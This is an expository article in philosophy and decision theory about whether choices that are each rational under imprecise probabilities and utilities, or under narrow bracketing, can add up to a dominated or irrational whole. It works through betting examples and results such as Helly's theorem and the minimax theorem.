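# Coherence across separate decisions: whether choices that are each rational can add up to an irrational whole

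## How does one choose rationally without precise probabilities and utilities?

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, or what a person should do given what they believe and want. Most of it takes decisions one at a time and sorts the options in each into rational and irrational ones. But people make many decisions, and how well they end up doing depends on all of them together. Coherence across separate decisions concerns whether choices that are each rational can add up to an irrational whole. This question is hardest when people's beliefs and desires do not come with exact numbers, and addressing it requires some background on how such people can make even one choice rationally.

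### Expected utility

The standard theory assumes exact probabilities and utilities. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly someone believes that something is true, and a utility measures how strongly they want it to be true. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose Ana can pay £3 for a ticket that returns £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Suppose also that every pound matters equally to her, so that pounds can stand in for utilities. Rain leaves her £7 up, dry weather £3 down. If her probability for rain is 0.4, the expected utility of buying is

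0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2.8 − 1.8 = 1

and the expected utility of not buying is 0, so she should buy. With a probability of 0.2 the same sum comes to 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, and she should keep her money. The two options tie at 0.3.

The philosopher Paul Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, holds that for ideal agents with precise probabilities and utilities, an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected utility, meaning that no other available option has more.

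### Where the numbers give out

Ana may have no exact probability for rain. Weirich begins with a graduate deciding whether to enter medical school, who cannot put an exact figure on her chances of succeeding there or on how much she would like being a physician. Vague probabilities come from a lack of evidence, and vague utilities often come from a lack of experience. For example, someone who has never eaten passion fruit may have no exact utility for eating one. Missing evidence can also make utilities vague. A person may know exactly how much she values a thousand dollars but have no exact utility for a lottery ticket that could win it, because she does not know how many tickets there are. Even Weirich's idealised agents, who reflect instantly and without effort, can have imprecise probabilities and utilities, because reflection cannot make up for missing evidence.

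The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate. Why should one's probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497? The entry also compares two coins. The first is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has seen the second tossed, and its bias could be anything. A single exact probability of heads would presumably be 0.5 for both, although there is a good deal of evidence for that number with the first coin and none with the second.

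Defenders of exact probabilities reply that a few more tosses would hardly change the probability for the familiar coin but would change it a lot for the strange one. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin now. Other defenders hold that evidence always supports some exact probability and that people merely lack the computing power to find it. Even if this is right, people often have no exact number and have to decide anyway.

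A person with imprecise utilities may be unable to compare two options. Weirich mentions a choice between hiking along a ridge in the Olympic National Park and hearing the Chicago Symphony Orchestra play Beethoven's Ninth. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one option, such as a slightly better lunch on the hike, should make her prefer it. But if she can't compare the two, she may still have no preference after the improvement.

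In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Isaac Levi (1999) calls a person's probability "imprecise" if she has an exact one but cannot identify it, and "indeterminate" if she has no exact one. Many writers, including Weirich, now use "imprecise" for the indeterminate case as well. On Levi's account, someone who has an exact probability but cannot identify it is still committed to choosing in every decision as if the same number were correct. It is much less obvious whether someone with no exact probability has a similar commitment.

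### Quantizations and the permissive rule

One way to represent a person who lacks exact probabilities and utilities is to collect all the exact assignments that fit. A *quantization* is a pair of one exact probability assignment and one exact utility assignment that is compatible with everything the person believes and wants. In the words of Weirich (2001), in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the two assignments "together coherently quantify an agent's beliefs and desires". A person with exact beliefs and desires has a single quantization, apart from the arbitrary choice of a scale for utility, while everyone else has a set of them.

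If Ana will say only that the probability of rain is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.4, her set includes a quantization that puts it at 0.2, another that puts it at 0.31, and so on through the range. If her utilities are also vague, the set is larger. Levi pairs every permissible probability assignment with every permissible utility assignment, so three probability assignments and two utility assignments would make six pairs.

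The set holds more information than a list of ranges does, because it also shows how the probabilities are linked, which matters when someone holds two bets at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. A bet that pays £1 on blue therefore has an expected value anywhere from nothing to about 67p, as does the same bet on yellow. Together, the two bets are worth about 67p under every quantization, because whatever makes blue more likely makes yellow less likely by the same amount. The two ranges alone would allow any value from nothing to £1.33.

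According to the *permissive rule*, an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected utility under at least one quantization in the set. Levi's term for such an option is *E-admissible*. Weirich credits the idea to the statistician I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952). As Weirich reports it, Good's rule covers people whose beliefs call for a set of probability assignments. Weirich extends it to imprecise utilities by applying it to pairs of probability and utility assignments.

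Buying the ticket is best for Ana under every quantization on which the probability of rain is at least 0.3, and keeping her money is best under every quantization on which it is at most 0.3. She can therefore rationally do either.

Some people find the permissive rule unhelpful. Weirich considers a professor, content with her job, who must decide whether to accept an administrative post in which she might improve her university. She neither prefers one of the jobs nor is indifferent between them, so the rule allows her to choose either. Weirich suspects that anyone dissatisfied with that verdict thinks she has not reflected enough. If she vividly imagined the inflexible routine and additional paperwork, she might find that she could compare the jobs. He therefore requires a person to make her probabilities and utilities as precise as is warranted before applying the rule. In his 2021 book,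 he maintains that nothing supports a stricter rule than this.

### Two rival rules

A more lenient rival rule permits every *unbeaten* option (the usual technical term is "maximal"). An option is unbeaten if the person prefers no single alternative to it. She prefers one option to another when it has the higher expected utility under every quantization in her set. Levi names the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley among those who accept this rule.

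Any option that passes the permissive rule is also unbeaten. If it is best under some quantization, no alternative does better under that quantization, so no alternative does better under all of them. With only two options the converse also holds, and the rules agree. With three or more, an option can be unbeaten without being best under any quantization. Even Weirich blurs this difference when he says the permissive rule in effect requires only "that the option picked be such that no other option is preferred", which describes the unbeaten options.

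The other rival, from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, is more cautious. They started from a well-known puzzle about betting. In Weirich's simplified version, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 green, and a second holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whether the $100 prize is for red or for green. No exact probability can explain both preferences, since red and green in the second urn would each have to be less than half likely.

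Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure starts with all the probability assignments that a person's information does not rule out. She discards those with too little evidence behind them, and she discards more if she is willing to take a greater risk of throwing out the correct one. She then applies the *maximin expected utility rule*, which is to pick the option whose lowest expected utility under the remaining assignments is highest. If every mixture of balls remains possible, the lowest expected value is $0 for a bet on the mystery urn and $50 for a bet on the known urn, so she picks the known urn for either colour. When she has full information about the probabilities, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

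If outcomes are counted only in money, the permissive rule allows a bet on either urn. Weirich thinks the rule can still explain the usual preference if an outcome includes everything that comes with it, including the risk. A person who dislikes the extra risk in the mystery urn then values all its outcomes a little less, so betting on it has the lower expected utility. Weirich objects to maximin because it makes caution compulsory. Perhaps rationality requires that much aversion to risk, but he thinks there are too many competing accounts of risk to build any one of them into the rule.

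*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six criteria, one of which is based on each option's highest expected utility instead of its lowest.

### Three gambles

The three rules give different results in an example from Levi. Let H be a proposition of uncertain truth, and let dollars stand in for utilities. Gamble G1 pays $55 if H is true and loses $45 otherwise. Gamble G2 loses $45 if H is true and pays $55 otherwise. The third option, R, is to refuse both and get nothing. Levi lets the probability of H be anything from 0 to 1, but a range from 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same results. If *p* is the probability of H, G1 has an expected value of 55*p* − 45(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 45, and G2 has an expected value of 55 − 100*p*.

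| Probability of H | G1 | G2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$35 | $45 | $0 |
| 0.3 | −$15 | $25 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $25 | −$15 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $45 | −$35 | $0 |

R is unbeaten because neither gamble is better than R throughout the range. G1 has a negative expected value when *p* is below 0.45, and G2 does when *p* is above 0.55. But R is never best, because the expected values of G1 and G2 always add up to $10, so at least one of them is worth $5 or more at every probability. The permissive rule therefore allows G1 and G2 and forbids R. The maximin rule requires R, because its lowest expected value is $0, compared with −$35 for either gamble.

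Someone who chooses R can defend the choice by truthfully saying that she prefers no other option on the menu. Levi rejects this defense and changes the payoffs to show why. If each gamble instead wins $45 or loses $55, every option is still unbeaten, so a rule based only on pairwise preferences treats the two menus alike. But R is now the best option whenever *p* lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi thinks a sensible rule should distinguish between the menus on this basis, and the permissive rule does.

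The permissive rule also has a drawback, which Levi admits. In the original example, it allows R against G1 alone and against G2 alone, but forbids R when both gambles are available. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, considers this kind of pattern a flaw and prefers to permit the unbeaten options. For example, a diner who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be content with steak when all three are on the menu.

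The disagreement would vanish if people could always randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between G1 and G2 has an expected value of $5 whether H is true or false, and everyone in the dispute prefers that to R. Levi reports Walley's observation that the permissive rule and the unbeaten standard coincide once all such mixtures are available, but he regards such decisions as the exception. When only the three original options are available, his case against R looks stronger, since the only defence of R is that the person cannot tell which of the gambles is better than it.

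### From one decision to several

So far there has been one menu at a time. A *decision problem* is a set of options of which a person must choose exactly one. Suppose that Ana faces two of them. On Monday she chooses between G1 and R, and on Tuesday between G2 and R, with the same H deciding both gambles and no news about H in between. A *package* is one option from each decision problem, and here there are four:

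| Monday | Tuesday | Total if H is true | Total if H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | $0 | $0 |
| G1 | R | $55 | −$45 |
| R | G2 | −$45 | $55 |
| G1 | G2 | $10 | $10 |

The *combined problem* is the single decision problem whose options are these four packages.

The permissive rule allows each refusal on its own, because refusing G1 is best if H is improbable enough and refusing G2 is best if H is probable enough. But if Ana refuses both, she gets nothing when she could have had $10 for certain. According to Levi, Walley raised this kind of worry about people who follow the maximin rule in each choice, and it evidently applies to the permissive rule too.

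If a person makes several choices, each allowed by the permissive rule, can they add up to a package that is not best under any single quantization, or even one that does worse than another available package however things turn out? If so, has the person done anything irrational?

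## Can choices that are each best under some quantization be best together under none?

Choices that are each best under some quantization can be best together under none, and the person who makes them may be certain to lose money. Weirich gives an example with two $0.60 tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Suppose Ana's probability for rain now ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The permissive rule allows her to buy the rain ticket because, under the quantization that puts rain at 0.6, the ticket is worth exactly its price, so buying it is as good as keeping her money. It allows her to buy the dry ticket for the same reason, since the probability of a dry day is 0.6 when the probability of rain is 0.4. But only one ticket will pay, so if Ana buys both, she spends $1.20 to get $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the weather.

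Each purchase only ties with not buying, but the example does not depend on the tie. At $0.55 a ticket, buying the rain ticket is better than not buying it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.55, and buying the dry ticket is better whenever that probability is below 0.45. The two together still lose $0.10. Ana's refusals of G1 and G2 have the same structure, as does a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, except that there the person passes up a certain gain.

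In all these cases the rule permits each choice without requiring it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, call a bet favourable if a person must take it when the only alternative is not to bet. They prove that favourable bets never add up to a certain loss. If some bets added up to a certain loss, their total would have a negative expected value under every probability assignment. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its parts, so under any assignment at least one of the bets would have a negative expected value. Declining that bet would be better under that assignment, so the bet would not be favourable.

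### The overlap test

If utility is additive and no choice affects the states or options in another problem, a package of choices is best under a given quantization if and only if each choice is best under that quantization in its own problem. The package therefore passes the permissive rule in the combined problem only if there is at least one quantization under which every choice is best.

The proof is short. Let the package consist of the options *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, one from each problem, and let E(*a*ᵢ) be the expected utility that *a*ᵢ contributes under the quantization in question. Since utility is additive, the package has an expected utility of

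E(*a*₁) + E(*a*₂) + … + E(*a*ₙ)

If every option is best in its own problem, no substitution can raise any term, so no other package has a higher sum. If some *a*ᵢ is not best in its own problem, that problem contains a better option *b*ᵢ. Ana could replace *a*ᵢ with *b*ᵢ and keep her other choices, because they do not restrict this one. This would raise one term without changing the rest, so the original package was not best.

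A package is therefore best under at least one quantization if and only if the collections share a quantization, called a *common quantization*. With the rain tickets at $0.60, the collection for the rain ticket contains only the quantization that assigns rain 0.6, and the collection for the dry ticket contains only the one that assigns it 0.4, so there is no common quantization.

The proof works even when the choices depend on the same event, as both tickets depend on a single day's weather, because expected values add whether or not the gambles are related. It does require that buying a ticket does not change the probability of rain.

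Someone with exact probabilities and utilities has only one quantization, so if each of her choices is best, they are all best under the same quantization. Even for someone with several quantizations, permitted choices are all best under at least one of them if the rule allows more than one option in only one problem. A conflict requires at least two problems in which different options are best under different quantizations.

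When the permissive rule is applied to separate problems, each choice must be best under some quantization, which can differ from problem to problem. When the rule is applied to the combined problem, every choice must be best under the same quantization. The same difference separates unbeaten options from permitted ones (defined in Troffaes (2007), in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*). An unbeaten option can rely on a different assignment against each alternative, while a permitted one needs a single assignment against them all.

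Weirich's answer to the rain tickets is that people should keep track of the bets they have already made and judge new ones by their effect on net wealth. This works if Ana compares whole packages, since buying both tickets is not best under any quantization, but it fails if she compares only the options still open to her. If she already holds the rain ticket and the probability of rain is 0.4, stopping there has an expected value of −$0.20. Adding the dry ticket gives her −$0.20 for certain, which is no worse, so the rule still allows the purchase. At $0.55 a ticket, adding it is better under that quantization, at −$0.10 instead of −$0.15. When utility is additive, what she already holds adds the same amount to both options, so counting it does not change how they compare.

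### Why checking pairs is not enough

Comparing choices two at a time can miss a conflict among them, even if every pair has a common quantization. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. Ana's probability for each candidate winning can be anything from 0 to 0.5, provided that the three add up to 1. For each candidate, she can buy a $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. Buying a ticket is best when its candidate has a probability of at least 0.4.

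| Probabilities of A, B and C | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket on C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $0.10 | $0.10 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | $0.10 | −$0.40 | $0.10 | −$0.20 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −$0.40 | $0.10 | $0.10 | −$0.20 |

The table gives the expected gain on each ticket. For any two of the purchases, there is a quantization under which both are best, because two candidates can each have a probability of 0.5. No quantization makes all three best, because each candidate would need a probability of at least 0.4, and the three would add up to at least 1.2. If Ana bought all three tickets, she would pay $1.20 and get back exactly $1.

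When her utilities are fixed and her probabilities form a convex set, a result in geometry called Helly's theorem gives the number of choices she has to check together. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The theorem is that, for any finite collection of convex sets in *d* dimensions, if every *d* + 1 of them have a point in common, then there is a point common to all of them. So it is enough to check pairs for intervals on a line, and triples for convex shapes on a page.

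The theorem can be applied by treating each probability assignment as a point. If *n* states matter, an assignment consists of *n* probabilities that add up to 1, so *n* − 1 of them determine the last one and the space has *n* − 1 dimensions. The assignments under which an option is best form a convex set. If the option is at least as good as a rival under two assignments, it is at least as good under any mixture of them, because the option's expected utility minus the rival's is a weighted sum of the probabilities, and its value under the mixture lies between its two original values, neither of which is negative. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, likewise conclude that these assignments form a closed convex set when the utility is held constant.

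With *n* states, a package has a common quantization if every *n* of its choices do. Checking pairs is enough when everything depends on whether it rains, and checking triples is enough with three candidates. In general, checking smaller groups is not enough. If there are ten candidates and Ana's probabilities are completely open, she might buy a ticket on each at $0.11. Any nine purchases have a common quantization, since nine probabilities of 0.11 add up to 0.99, but buying all ten loses her $0.10. Smaller groups are sometimes enough. If Ana were certain that C had a probability of exactly 0.2 in the three-candidate election, only one number would remain open, and checking pairs would be enough.

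Levi's theory requires Ana's own probabilities to form a convex set, but Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which this restriction seems wrong. Two medical experts are advising on a patient who may be allergic to a treatment. One gives an allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, while the other gives an allergy 0.6 and sunshine 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent. In an equal mixture of their opinions, the two are not independent, because the probability of an allergy is 0.5 overall but 0.56 if it is sunny.

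Now take three options. The first treatment is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and the second is worth 1 if the patient has the allergy and 0 otherwise. The third option is to pay a fee of 0.01 and choose between the treatments according to the weather. Both experts give this weather plan an expected utility of 0.55, but one gives the first treatment 0.6 and the other gives the second treatment 0.6. Under the mixture, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.5 and the weather plan still has 0.55, so it becomes the best option. Adding the mixture therefore makes the permissive rule allow a plan that both experts reject. Troffaes points out that adding mixtures never changes which options are unbeaten. The weather plan was already unbeaten, because each expert thinks it is better than one of the treatments.

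Without convexity, there may be no useful limit on how many choices must be checked together. If Ana's set consists of the opinions of ten experts and nothing in between, she could make ten choices that are each best according to all but one expert, a different one each time. Any nine of the choices would be best together under some quantization, but no quantization would make all ten best. This can happen even when only three states matter.

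### When utilities vary as well

The shortcut can also fail if utilities are imprecise, even when the probabilities and the utilities each form a convex set. Suppose that H has a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Ana has never tasted passion fruit, and a crate of it could be worth anything from $10 to $90 to her, with every crate worth as much as any other. She faces four decision problems, at prices of $20, $40, $60 and $80. At $40, her options are:

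- to buy a crate for $40 if H is true
- to buy a crate for $40 if a spinner with a known 40% chance of success succeeds, and to receive $2 in cash either way

The other problems follow the same pattern, so that at $60, for example, the spinner has a 60% chance of success. Let *p* be the probability of H and *v* the value of a crate in dollars. Buying a crate at $40 is worth *v* − 40. The first option achieves this with a probability of *p*, and the second with a probability of 0.4 plus $2. The first is therefore best when

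(*p* − 0.4)(*v* − 40) ≥ 2

This is true if H is likely and crates are valuable, or if H is unlikely and crates are not worth much. The left side is 4 when *p* is 0.2 and *v* is 20, and also when *p* is 0.6 and *v* is 60. Halfway between those two quantizations, when *p* is 0.4 and *v* is 40, it is 0. The quantizations that support the option form two separate pieces, so the set is not convex and Helly's theorem does not apply.

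If Ana makes all four purchases depend on H, any three of her choices have a common quantization, but no quantization supports all four. Two numbers, *p* and *v*, determine a quantization, so if the theorem applied, she would have to check only three choices at a time. Without the $40 purchase, for instance, *p* = 0.4 and *v* = 40 support the other three. But whatever *p* and *v* are, the average of *p* and *v*/100 is within 0.1 of at least one of the spinners' chances. In the problem with that spinner, the left side of the inequality is at most 1, because two numbers with a given average have the largest product when they are equal. With prices closer together and a smaller cash payment, the same construction gives packages of any size in which the full set of choices has no common quantization but every smaller set does.

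### No common quantization, but no certain loss

If one package does better than another however things turn out, it has the higher expected utility under every quantization, so a dominated package never has a common quantization. But a package can also lack a common quantization without being dominated.

Suppose the probability of H is between 0.4 and 0.6. Ana can buy ten tickets, all or none, for $0.45 each, and each pays $1 if H is true. Separately, she can buy one ticket for $0.45 that pays $1 if H is false. Refusing the ten is best when the probability of H is at most 0.45, and refusing the single ticket is best when it is at least 0.55, so no quantization makes both refusals best.

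| Package | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 0.4 | Expected gain at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy the ten only | $5.50 | −$4.50 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
| Buy the single ticket only | −$0.45 | $0.55 | $0.15 | −$0.05 |
| Buy all eleven | $5.05 | −$3.95 | −$0.35 | $1.45 |

Each of the three packages that involve buying something loses money in one of the two states, so none of them dominates refusing everything. None is better than refusing under every quantization either, since each has a negative expected gain at one end of the range. The permissive rule nevertheless forbids refusing everything in the combined problem.

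The problem comes from the size of the bundle. If Ana could buy one ticket on H instead of ten, she could buy it and the ticket against H for $0.90 and get $1 back for certain, so refusing both would be dominated. With two tickets on H in the bundle, buying everything would gain her $0.65 if H is true and lose her $0.35 if it is false. Refusing would no longer be dominated, but buying would still be better under every quantization, with an expected gain of between $0.05 and $0.25. With ten, the tickets on H so outweigh the one against it that buying everything is close to a plain bet on H.

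Ana can even them out by randomising. She buys the single ticket and uses a spinner to give herself a one-in-ten chance of buying the bundle. If *p* is the probability of H, the single ticket has an expected gain of 0.55 − *p*. The bundle has an expected gain of 10*p* − 4.5, so a one-in-ten chance of buying it adds *p* − 0.45. The two add up to $0.10 whatever *p* is, so under every quantization the randomised package has a higher expected value than refusing everything. She could still lose $3.95, if she ends up buying the bundle and H is false.

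How much this matters to someone who will not randomise is debatable. Bradley finds it odd to fault an option because it would fail in a larger menu that includes mixtures, when the person is choosing from a smaller menu without them. The permissive rule forbids the two refusals whether or not the randomised package is available, while the unbeaten standard forbids them only if it is.

### The general result for randomised packages

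A general result guarantees that some randomised package does better here. Suppose that utilities are fixed, that there are finitely many states and packages, and that the person's probability assignments form a closed convex set (a closed set includes its own edges). Then a package is best under no quantization if and only if some randomised package is better than it under every quantization.

One direction is easy to prove. Under any probability assignment, the expected utility of a randomised package is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the packages it mixes, so at least one of those packages does at least as well as the average. If the randomised package is better than the original, then so is that package, and the original is not best under that assignment.

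The other direction uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928 as a result about games. Let *a* be a package that is best under no probability assignment in the person's set. In the game used here, one player picks a randomised package *m* and an opponent picks an assignment *p* from that set. The opponent then pays the first player E(*m*) − E(*a*), the amount by which *m* improves on *a* under *p*.

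If the opponent has to pick an assignment *p* first, the first player can always win something by responding with a package that does better than *a* under *p*. Such a package exists because *a* is not best under *p*. The largest improvement available changes continuously with *p*, and the set of assignments is closed and bounded, so some assignment makes this improvement smallest. That smallest improvement, ε, is greater than zero because *a* is not best under that assignment either.

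By the minimax theorem, the first player can secure just as much by moving first:

max over *m* of min over *p* of [E(*m*) − E(*a*)] = min over *p* of max over *m* of [E(*m*) − E(*a*)] = ε

The theorem applies because both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and the payment is linear in each player's choice. So there is a single randomised package that is better than *a* by at least ε under every assignment, which completes the proof.

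In the example with ten tickets, ε is $0.10. The opponent's best choice is to set the probability of H at 0.45, where buying the single ticket alone and buying all eleven tickets each have an expected gain of $0.10. At every other probability in the range, some package has a higher expected gain. The randomised package has an expected gain of $0.10 whatever the probability of H.

Schervish and colleagues give a different proof of a version of this result, using planes that separate convex sets. They also show that the mixture can always be made only from options the permissive rule allows. Ana's randomised package is such a mixture, since it randomises between buying the single ticket and buying all eleven, each of which is best under some quantization.

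Seidenfeld and colleagues credit an important special case to the game theorist David Pearce (1984). If an option is not best under any probability assignment, including those the person rules out, then some mixture has a higher expected utility in every state. Ana's refusal of all eleven tickets is an example. No probability of H from 0 to 1 makes both refusals best, and the randomised package gains $0.10 on average whether H is true or false.

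The result is weaker when the only common quantizations are ones that the person rules out. In the example with three candidates, Ana might leave her probabilities open except that she puts C at 0.3 or more. She buys a $0.40 ticket on A and another on B. Each purchase is best under some of her quantizations, because either candidate could have a probability as high as 0.7. Both are best under the same quantization only if A and B each have a probability of at least 0.4, which leaves C with at most 0.2. Buying nothing is better by at least $0.10 under every one of her quantizations, but not in every state, since her tickets gain her $0.20 unless C wins. No randomised package is better in every state either, because her purchases would be best if A, B and C had probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, even though she rejects those probabilities.

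The result can fail if the set of probabilities is missing part of its edge. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states and three options, measured in units of utility:

- *f*₁ pays 0.2 in every state
- *f*₂ pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the others
- *g* pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states

If the first two states have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected utilities of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *g* are 0.2, *p*₁ and 0.2 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂. The person's *p*₁ is never more than 1/3, and her *p*₂ is never more than 2*p*₁. When *p*₁ is 0.2 or less, *p*₂ must be strictly less than 2*p*₁. This removes exactly the points at which *g* would tie for best, so *g* is best under none of her assignments. But no mixture of *f*₁ and *f*₂ is better than *g* under all of them. Her set still includes the part of the edge *p*₂ = 2*p*₁ where *p*₁ is more than 0.2, and there *f*₁ alone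 only ties with *g*. Any mixture that includes some of *f*₂ does worse than *g* near the removed points. This complication does not arise if the set of probabilities includes its edges.

Imprecise utilities are a more serious obstacle. In the passion fruit example, making all four purchases depend on H is best under no quantization, but no other package is better under all of them, even with randomising. The two extreme quantizations show why. In one, *p* is 0.1 and *v* is 10; in the other, *p* is 0.9 and *v* is 90. For each, the table shows how Ana's expected gain changes if she switches one purchase from H to the spinner.

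| Price | Change at 0.1 and $10 | Change at 0.9 and $90 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | −$47 | −$46 |
| $40 | −$7 | −$23 | −$30 |
| $60 | −$23 | −$7 | −$30 |
| $80 | −$47 | $1 | −$46 |

Whichever purchases she switches, and with whatever probability, the changes under the two quantizations add up to less than zero, so she does worse under at least one of them. The permissive rule therefore forbids her package in the combined problem, even though no alternative is better under every quantization.

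## Can separate choices combine badly even when probabilities and utilities are precise?

Separate choices can combine badly even for someone with exact probabilities and utilities. The causes are easiest to find by starting with a case in which nothing can go wrong and then dropping its assumptions.

### When separate choices are safe

By the overlap test, Ana's separate choices cannot combine badly if she has a single quantization, her utility is additive, and her finitely many problems do not affect one another. Choosing the best option in each problem then gives her the best package overall.

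Another proof shows a little more. Let *M*ᵢ be the highest expected utility available in problem *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the amount by which Ana's choice falls short of it. Her package then has an expected utility of

(*M*₁ + … + *M*ₙ) − (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

No package can be worth more than the total of the best options in each choice, so hers falls short of the best package by exactly the sum of her separate shortfalls. If she always chooses the best option, that sum is zero. If she makes twenty choices that are each within $1 of the best, her package is within $20 of the best.

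Whether separate choices can combine badly depends on whether utility is additive. Camara (2021) proves in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that an expected-utility maximiser can make each choice without regard to the others, whatever problems she faces, only if her utility is additive. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) has a similar result for bundles of goods, where utility has to be linear.

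For money, additivity is a strong assumption. If Ana cares only about her total winnings, her utility is additive only if an extra $100 adds the same utility however much she has already won. She would then value every gamble at its expected value and pay nothing to avoid risk. Most people do not value gambles this way. If they decide each problem as if it were the only one they faced, which economists call *narrow bracketing*, the proof does not guarantee that their choices combine well.

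### A dominated pair of choices

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time, and to look at both before choosing. The first was between

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and otherwise nothing

and the second was between

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise nothing

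Only 16% chose B and 13% chose C, according to Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, which leaves 84% for A and 87% for D. Most people, 73%, chose both A and D. If the two gambles are independent, the packages are:

| Package | Possible totals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of $240, 75% chance of −$760 | −$510 |
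| B and C | 25% chance of $250, 75% chance of −$750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of $1,000, 37.5% chance of $0, 56.25% chance of −$1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each case. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to want A and D. A and D could still turn out better, because the two packages depend on different gambles. If B's gamble fails and D's succeeds, A and D gain $240 while B and C lose $750. But the reverse is equally likely, and B and C then come out ahead by slightly more. B and C have the better distribution of totals, which economists call *stochastic dominance*. When Tversky and Kahneman described the two packages as single gambles, everyone chose B and C.

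D is B with $1,000 taken off both outcomes. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so they give up $10 on average to avoid the gamble in B and then accept the same gamble in D. They end up with one gamble, as they would have with B and C, but are $10 poorer.

### Who is at risk

Tversky and Kahneman's example relies on a change from avoiding risk to seeking it. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that a much smaller change in risk attitude is enough. Unless a narrow bracketer has constant absolute risk aversion, she will choose a dominated package in some pair of independent decisions with two options each.

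Suppose that Ana never seeks risk, and that her utility for winning *x* dollars in a problem is √*x*. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so she values it at $25. She values a toss for $400 or $300 at about $348.21. Now she faces two problems:

- $26 for certain, or a toss for $100 or nothing
- $348 for certain, or a toss for $400 or $300

Taking each problem alone, she accepts the $26 and then the toss for $400 or $300, for a total of $426 or $326. The opposite choices would give her $448 or $348, with the same chances.

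The general proof works in the same way. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount a person values as highly as the gamble, and its *risk premium* is its expected value minus that amount. In the example, adding $300 to both outcomes of the smaller toss reduces the risk premium from $25 to about $1.79.

Take any gamble *L* with expected value *m*, and suppose that its risk premium, π(*L*), falls when *d* is added to every outcome. Offer Ana slightly more than the certainty equivalent of *L* in place of *L*, and slightly less than the certainty equivalent of *L* + *d* in place of *L* + *d*. She takes the sure amount in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Leaving out the small adjustments, her total is

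*m* − π(*L*) + *L* + *d*

and the opposite choices would give her

*m* + *d* − π(*L* + *d*) + *L*

Both totals contain the gamble *L*, but the second is larger by π(*L*) − π(*L* + *d*), whatever *L* pays. If the premium rises instead of falling, the same construction works with the two gambles swapped.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider someone who maximises a weighted average of the utility of her total and the utilities of the separate results. Unless her risk aversion is constant, there is a pair of decisions in which she chooses a dominated package, however little weight she gives to the separate results.

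### Why constant risk aversion is an exception

The construction fails if adding a fixed sum to every outcome never changes the risk premium. Among people who maximise expected utility, this is true only of those with *constant absolute risk aversion*. If they dislike risk, their utility function has the form −e^(−*rx*), where *x* is money and *r* is a positive number that measures how strongly they dislike it. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is then

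CE(*X*) = −(1/*r*) ln E[e^(−*rX*)]

If *X* and *Y* are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so

E[e^(−*r*(*X* + *Y*))] = E[e^(−*rX*)] × E[e^(−*rY*)]

Taking logarithms and dividing by −*r* gives

CE(*X* + *Y*) = CE(*X*) + CE(*Y*)

Certainty equivalents therefore add up as additive utilities do, although the utility of the total is not a sum. If Ana picks the gamble with the highest certainty equivalent in each problem, her package has the highest certainty equivalent overall.

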